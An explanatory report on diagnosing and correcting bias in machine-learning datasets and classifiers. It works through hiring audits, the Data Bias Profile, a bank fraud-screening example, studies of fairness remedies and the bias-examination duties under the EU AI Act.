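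Because the researchers had made the applicants comparable, both age groups should have had the same callback rate. If the decisions about younger applicants were right, employers passed over about a quarter of the older applicants they should have called (1 − 14.0 / 18.7). Ceccon and colleagues injected a similar amount of bias in one test by flipping 20% of a group's positive labels, so that amount looks realistic.

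Sariola and colleagues then trained classifiers to imitate the employers, with each classifier calling back its top 16% of applicants. They tested a common remedy, which is to equalise the groups' base rates, here the callback rates. To do this, they randomly deleted training data for older applicants who had received no callback.

They also repaired the labels. They used a random forest to estimate how much being young raised each person's chance of a callback, then removed callbacks from some younger applicants and gave them to the same number of older ones until the callback rates matched. This resembles massaging, except that it picks people by the estimated effect of age. Based on the paper's counts, this requires changing about 408 labels in each group, or 2% of the data in total.

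The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. A false positive here is an undeserved callback, so a positive number means the classifier favours younger applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | Difference, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | As recorded | +3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalised | As recorded | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised | Repaired | +4.2 points |
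| Labels repaired | Repaired | +1.7 points |

Equalising the callback rates seemed to remove the advantage of younger applicants, and even reverse it, when the results were compared with the employers' decisions. The advantage was still there when they were compared with the repaired labels, at 9.5 points for a neural network. Deleting records to equalise the rates leaves every remaining label as the employer set it. If an employer rejected an older applicant because of age, that rejection still counts as correct in both training and testing.

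The result was more extreme when the researchers also added selection bias by resampling the data so that 90% of younger applicants spoke Spanish, which employers valued, compared with 10% of older ones. A neural network trained with equalised callback rates then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the recorded labels and younger applicants by 27 points on the repaired ones.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Changing 408 labels in each group could move the difference by at most 5.5 points, even if the classifier had called back every person affected. The reported change for the random forest is 7.3 points, so the program must have changed more labels than necessary or the two tests must have differed in some other way. The published steps also select older applicants for whom age mattered least, which contradicts the paper's explanation. The classifiers predicted callbacks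 only slightly better than guessing. The audit's evidence that the labels were biased is stronger than the repair's evidence of how unfair each classifier was.

An audit measures how employers treat comparable résumés on average, so a single company would need to test its own recruiters to learn how biased its records are. An audit also cannot show which applicants would have done the job well.

### When a diagnosis fails without warning

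For most systems, auditors can't create comparable people to use as test cases, so they have to infer the cause of a gap between groups from the data. Roy and colleagues built a program that identifies whether a gap in synthetic patient data comes mainly from proxies or from wrong labels. It changes the proxy features and measures how much the predictions change, and it checks whether predictions disagree with the labels more often in one group.

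The program was right in all 144 cases where at most one cause was present and it had the correct list of proxy features. When both causes were present, it could identify only one, and it identified proxies in 21 cases and labels in 27. When proxies were the cause but the researchers set it to check the wrong features, it found no significant problem in 36 of 48 cases and identified labels as the cause in the other 12, and nothing in its output indicated a mistake.

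Real cases often resemble these harder tests. The Colombian skin data had changed in three ways at once, and the Dutch childcare records probably combined biased tips with false accusations. The program also compared each population with a copy that was identical except for the bias, which no hospital or benefits office can do.

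## Choosing an intervention from a diagnosis of the data

A real bank has no bias-free copy of its records, so it has to diagnose bias from the records themselves. Ceccon and colleagues propose using a Data Bias Profile for this, a short set of numbers that describes a dataset. It is meant to help developers judge how likely a model is to discriminate and which kind of remedy might help.

### Three measures

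The profile compares an advantaged group a with a disadvantaged group d. Its first measure is the representation difference:

RD = P(Z = a) − P(Z = d)

RD is 0 when the groups are the same size and 0.6 when they make up 80% and 20% of the data. Whether a value is good depends on the population. If 80% of a bank's applicants are young, an accurate sample would have an RD of 0.6.

The second measure is proxy strength, which the researchers also used in their experiments. It is the probability that a classifier trained to predict Z from the other features scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other.

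The third, the separation difference, is meant to detect label bias. An ordinary model first learns to predict Y. Let AUC(g, h) be the probability that it scores a random positive case from group g above a random negative case from group h. Then

within-group gap = AUC(a, a) − AUC(d, d)

cross-group gap = AUC(a, d) − AUC(d, a)

SD = (within-group gap + cross-group gap) / 2

The reasoning is that wrong labels in group d make its positive and negative cases harder to tell apart, which raises SD.

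None of the measures needs a test set with correct labels. To check them, Ceccon and colleagues added known biases to their datasets. They removed up to 95% of the disadvantaged group, flipped up to 95% of its positive labels, or added a feature made of Z plus random noise. Each measure rose with the bias it measures and stayed fairly steady under the other two, except on Compas, where SD barely rose as they flipped more labels. SD and proxy strength also became erratic when few members of the disadvantaged group were left.

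Ceccon and colleagues then compared two unaltered datasets. Adult splits almost evenly into married and unmarried people, so its RD is −0.04. In Folktables, 89% of people are white, so its RD is 0.78. Adult nevertheless has the larger equal-opportunity gap (0.36 compared with 0.05), along with much stronger proxies (0.99 compared with 0.68) and a higher SD. Group sizes alone would have suggested a bigger problem in Folktables.

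The profile also suggested that weakening the proxies would help in Adult and do little in Folktables. The results matched this prediction when the researchers removed the feature most closely related to Z from each dataset. However, the test covers only two datasets and one remedy, and it plots fairness but not accuracy. Strong proxies are not always a reason to delete information about the group. In the class-conditional experiments by Pombal and colleagues, leaving out Z made false positive rates less equal.

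### What a separability gap can mean

Ceccon and colleagues describe the Adult dataset as having considerable label bias when they divide it by marital status. But they had not altered these labels, and high incomes are far more common among married people (45%) than unmarried people (7%). That difference can raise SD even if every label is correct.

In the bank example, suppose each group has 10,000 applications and group A has 200 recorded frauds. As before, the feature x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest applications and on 2 for fraudulent ones, and the model can tell the groups apart. The table shows four ways group B might differ, with each gap calculated as A's figure minus B's.

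| What differs in group B | Recorded frauds in B | Within-group gap | Cross-group gap | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud really is harder to recognise (it centres on 1.4) | 200 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 40 of the recorded frauds are honest people | 200 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Fraud really is half as common | 100 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Investigators overlooked half of 200 frauds | 100 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

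SD is almost the same in every row, although the labels are wrong in only two of them. In the first row, the bank needs better features for group B. In the second row, it needs to correct its labels, and better features would only help the model reproduce the investigators' mistakes.

Reporting the two gaps separately would be more useful than averaging them. A within-group gap can indicate a difference in separability or honest people recorded as fraudsters, while a cross-group gap can indicate a difference in prevalence or missed fraud. Neither gap can show whether the labels are right, which is the "no fair lunch" problem. Ceccon and colleagues could not have found this weakness in their tests, because they never added a real difference in prevalence or separability.

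The profile also has no thresholds for deciding when a bias is serious. Ceccon and colleagues recommend it for comparing datasets, but a bank usually has only one. With 200 recorded frauds in one group and 100 in the other, chance alone could move the within-group gap by about 0.03 in either direction, so an SD of 0.04 would be hard to interpret.

### A diagnosis for the example bank

The example bank flags 7% of honest applicants in group A and 3% in group B, and it misses 30% of the fraud in group A and 50% in group B. It can look for the cause in five steps.

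The first is group size. With 10,000 applications in each group, chance moves the false positive rates by only about half a percentage point, so the four-point gap is real. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the estimate of the gap more precise but probably not close it.

The next step is to compare prevalence, which is 2% in group A and 1% in group B. That difference is also far too large to be chance. In the earlier bell-curve example, a twofold difference in prevalence produced false positive rates of 7.0% and 3.4%, so prevalence could explain most of the gap.

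To check separability, the bank can compare how much fraud it would catch in each group at the same false positive rate. It should read this from its own scores, but bell curves give a rough answer. The distance between the centres for honest and fraudulent applicants is

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) + Φ⁻¹(TPR)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. This gives 1.48 + 0.52 = 2.00 for group A and 1.88 + 0 = 1.88 for group B. At a false positive rate of 5%, the bank would catch 64% of the fraud in group A and 59% in group B. With only 100 frauds in group B, that difference could easily be chance.

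Deleting Z ensures predictive equality if honest applicants look alike in both groups, which equal separability does not guarantee. The bank can test this by training a classifier to guess the age group of honest applicants from their other features. If nothing in those features reveals age, any model without Z will have equal false positive rates, because the same share of each group's honest applicants will fall above its cut-off. The features probably do reveal age, so deleting Z might narrow or widen the gap in false positive rates.

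These steps all assume that the labels are right, so the bank also needs to know who assigned them and how. It could have a second team investigate a random 30 of the recorded frauds in group A. If all 30 turn out to be real, the share of false fraud labels in that group is probably below 10%. Missed fraud takes more work to find. Suppose investigators had overlooked 100 frauds in group B, which would make its true prevalence equal to group A's. Those frauds would be spread among 9,900 records marked honest, and the bank would have to check about 300 of those records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It would also have to accept a few flagged applicants at random, because it has no outcomes for people it refused.

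The last step is to check for drift. The bank should compare each group's error rates in recent months with those from when it built the model. If fraud has become more common but both error rates are unchanged, predictive equality gives the bank no reason to replace the classifier. If honest applicants in one group now get flagged more often, their features have changed, and the bank needs new thresholds or a new model.

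If the labels pass these checks and nothing has drifted, the bank could bring both false positive rates to 5% by setting a separate threshold for each group. On the bell-curve estimates, it would then catch 128 frauds in group A and 59 in group B, for a total of 187 compared with 190 now. If the bank cannot use Z for live decisions, reweighing is the next candidate.

The conclusions differ in how well the evidence supports them.

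| Step | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | More records of the same kind will not close the gap | Supported by experiment |
| Prevalence | Doubling the prevalence can produce a gap of about this size | Proved, for the bell curves |
| Prevalence | The difference in prevalence caused this bank's gap | Conjectured |
| Separability | Deleting Z equalises false positive rates if honest applicants look alike | Proved |
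| Separability | Deleting age would help this bank | Conjectured |
| Labels | Massaging does harm if the labels are already right | Supported by experiment |
| Drift | A fixed classifier keeps its error rates if only prevalence changes | Proved |
| Remedy | Separate thresholds equalise false positive rates if the labels are right and applicants do not change | Proved, for large groups |
| Remedy | Reweighing will narrow the gap | Supported by experiment, though Amsterdam's results did not last in its pilot |

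It is also a conjecture that following the whole sequence works better than trying several remedies and keeping the best one.

### Evidence that matching helps

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit for trying remedies singly and in combination. The toolkit has twelve techniques, each listed with the main bias it addresses. Reweighing, for instance, addresses a link between group and outcome, massaging addresses label bias, and training a separate model for each group addresses features that mean different things in different groups.

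The researchers first generated synthetic datasets of patients, each containing a bias that one of the techniques should correct. They then predicted strokes in 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The table shows how the techniques affected the gap in error rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, between groups defined by race and gender.

| Result | Single remedies | Combined remedies |
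|---|---|---|
| Average change in the gap, synthetic data | −0.018 | −0.033 |
| Average change in the gap, stroke data | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Share of runs that narrowed the gap, stroke data | 22.3% | 26.2% |

Results for demographic parity were similar. On the stroke data, 27.4% of runs with a single remedy and 26.2% with a combination reduced the gap in selection rates. On average, the remedies widened both gaps, and combinations widened them more than single remedies did.

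The synthetic results suggest that a remedy helps when it fits the bias, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from the fit. Measuring that would require comparing matched pairs of remedy and bias with mismatched ones, such as massaging applied to data with correct labels, and Souligne and colleagues do not report that comparison. Nobody diagnosed the stroke data before applying the remedies, so the failures there are a warning against choosing a remedy without a diagnosis, but they provide little evidence about how well a diagnosis would guide the choice.

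The stroke data were also a hard test because several things changed between training and testing. The researchers trained the models on patients from six states and tested them on later patients from five others. The share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28%, and the stroke rate rose from 7.1% to 14.8%. A remedy that suited the training data might not have suited the test data.

Some of the paper's best results are doubtful. It reports that reweighing combined with separate models for each group cut the gap in error rates by 0.362 for a support vector machine, but that gap was only 0.174 to begin with. The final gap of 0.138 would be an improvement of 0.036, about a tenth of the reported figure.

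*ProbLog4Fairness* tests matching more directly, because the user has to describe the bias before training. For label bias, the user specifies the rates of both kinds of labelling error in each group. The program uses these rates to convert the model's estimate of a person's chance of deserving a positive record into their chance of having one, with the same formula as Favier and colleagues' model of label bias. Training then compares the converted figure with the records. Suppose raters overlooked 30% of the deserving people and made no other mistakes. If 56% of people with certain features have a positive record, the model learns that such people have an 80% chance of deserving one, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

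On synthetic data with 10,000 people, this method came close to a model trained on unbiased data, whether the data had label bias, measurement bias in the features or historical bias. When the groups really differed, it removed only the part of the difference that came from label bias, whereas massaging and a post-processing method pushed the whole difference towards zero. This is good evidence that a remedy designed for the right bias can beat a general one, but the researchers had specified in the program exactly which bias they had added.

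They also tested wrong assumptions about the strength of the bias. When the true rate of label errors was 30%, accuracy on the correct labels was highest with an assumed rate of 30%, and small errors in the assumed rate reduced accuracy only slightly. They did not test assuming the wrong type of bias, which could be much more harmful. In the earlier hiring example, half of the suitable people in group B were missing from the data, and 67% of the remaining people with strong CVs were suitable. If the employer wrongly assumed that raters had marked half of the suitable people unsuitable, the correction would double 67% to an impossible 133%. Training would then push the estimate towards 100%, although the true figure is 80%.

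The program cannot determine the strength of the bias on its own during training. For example, if 40% of a group's records are positive, the true figure could be 80% with half of the positive cases overlooked, or 50% with a fifth overlooked. The user therefore needs outside knowledge or a sample with correct labels. According to the paper, estimating the share of overlooked cases to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 184 truly positive cases from the group. The paper's formula is conservative, and a standard approximation gives about 96. Even at the lower figure, the example bank, which knows of only 100 frauds in group B, would need to check nearly all of them and also find the frauds it had overlooked.

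A detailed model of the bias can predict outcomes less accurately than a simple one. In one study, researchers used records of 856 students with both real exam results and guesses by annotators whom an earlier team had primed against boys. Programs that left out some kinds of error, including one that assumed annotators never passed a student who had really failed, predicted the real results better than the full program. The researchers suggest that the full program's error rates may have been poor estimates, because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed.

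### Guidance for practitioners

Even people with technical training find it hard to connect unfair results with a cause and a remedy. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023), 37 graduate students who had already taken a machine learning course attended a 45-minute lecture on how each stage of building a model can cause harm. Small teams then had 30 minutes to choose a field, such as lending or child welfare, and suggest causes of a harm and remedies for it.

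Many of the answers were vague or incoherent. One team said a child welfare tool disadvantaged Black families because it had only three categories for race, although one of those categories was for Black families. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive data collection. As Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical hiring model showed, more records don't help if they contain the same biased ratings. The exercise shows that the task is hard, but it had no comparison group with better guidance, so it can't show what would make the task easier.

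Black and colleagues recommend a "pipeline-aware" approach. A team that finds an unfair result lists the choices that might have caused it, from the definition of the task to the use of the model, and tests alternatives to the choices that are the most plausible causes. This approach is broader than diagnosing the data. For the US health programme that predicted costs, for example, the team would question the decision to predict costs.

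Upstart, a US lender, agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate its model for racial discrimination. The investigators found that approval rates differed between Black and white applicants. Under US law, a company may then have to adopt a less discriminatory model that works about as well. The investigators rejected the usual fairness algorithms, apparently because using race to alter a model carries legal risks of its own. Instead, they trained models on many combinations of features and measured the disparity in each.

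The search found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had updated its own. Black and colleagues think that tools for locating the cause could have sped up the search, though the case cannot prove it. They also see a legal advantage in the pipeline-aware approach, because a team can use race to compare finished models without using it to train them or make decisions.

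Research so far offers little help with this kind of search. Black and colleagues found about 300 papers that identify, measure or correct unfairness at a specific stage, and most of this work concerned the modelling stage. Few papers dealt with whether to build a model, how to define its task or how to monitor it in use.

*Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of remedies that act on the data and found gaps in this research too. Thirty-five studies altered existing data and six dealt with acquiring new data, but none did both. Among the studies that altered existing data, 23 removed harmful records or reduced their influence, 13 tried to improve labels, and seven removed features such as proxies.

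Only one of the 41 studies considered acquiring new labels, and it gave no strategy for doing so. This is a serious gap because new labels are often the most important evidence for a diagnosis. The bank cannot learn from its existing records whether investigators falsely accused older applicants, but reinvestigating 30 cases could provide substantial evidence. Deck and colleagues also found little guidance on when an organisation should collect more labels or which to collect first.

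In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, but developers were actively maintaining only 32% of them as of 2024.

### The duty to look for bias under EU law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, among other harms, and to take measures against them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The Act as adopted in 2024 excludes financial fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, so the duty might not cover the example bank's fraud screen, though it would cover a model that decides who gets a loan.

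These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards before they have to comply.

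An organisation cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups if it is not allowed to process data on ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The amendments add Article 4a, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which lets providers of high-risk systems process such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers of other AI systems can do so too, but only when strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Age and sex are not in this sensitive category, so a bank that compares age groups does not need the exception.

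The Act does not specify how to carry out the examination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that it leaves open which biases matter most and how much effort is enough. The details are supposed to come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. *Standardised bias?* reports that their joint AI committee has already approved two documents, one on data governance and quality and one on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression, both dated 2024.

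The AI Act standard specifically on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, an information sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists it as under development, and the German standards body DIN lists a draft dated November 2026.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation on the draft goes well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, companies may have to work with a first edition that has known faults. The standard's scope covers measures and requirements for assessing bias in data and from design choices, so it could supply some of the thresholds that the Data Bias Profile lacks.
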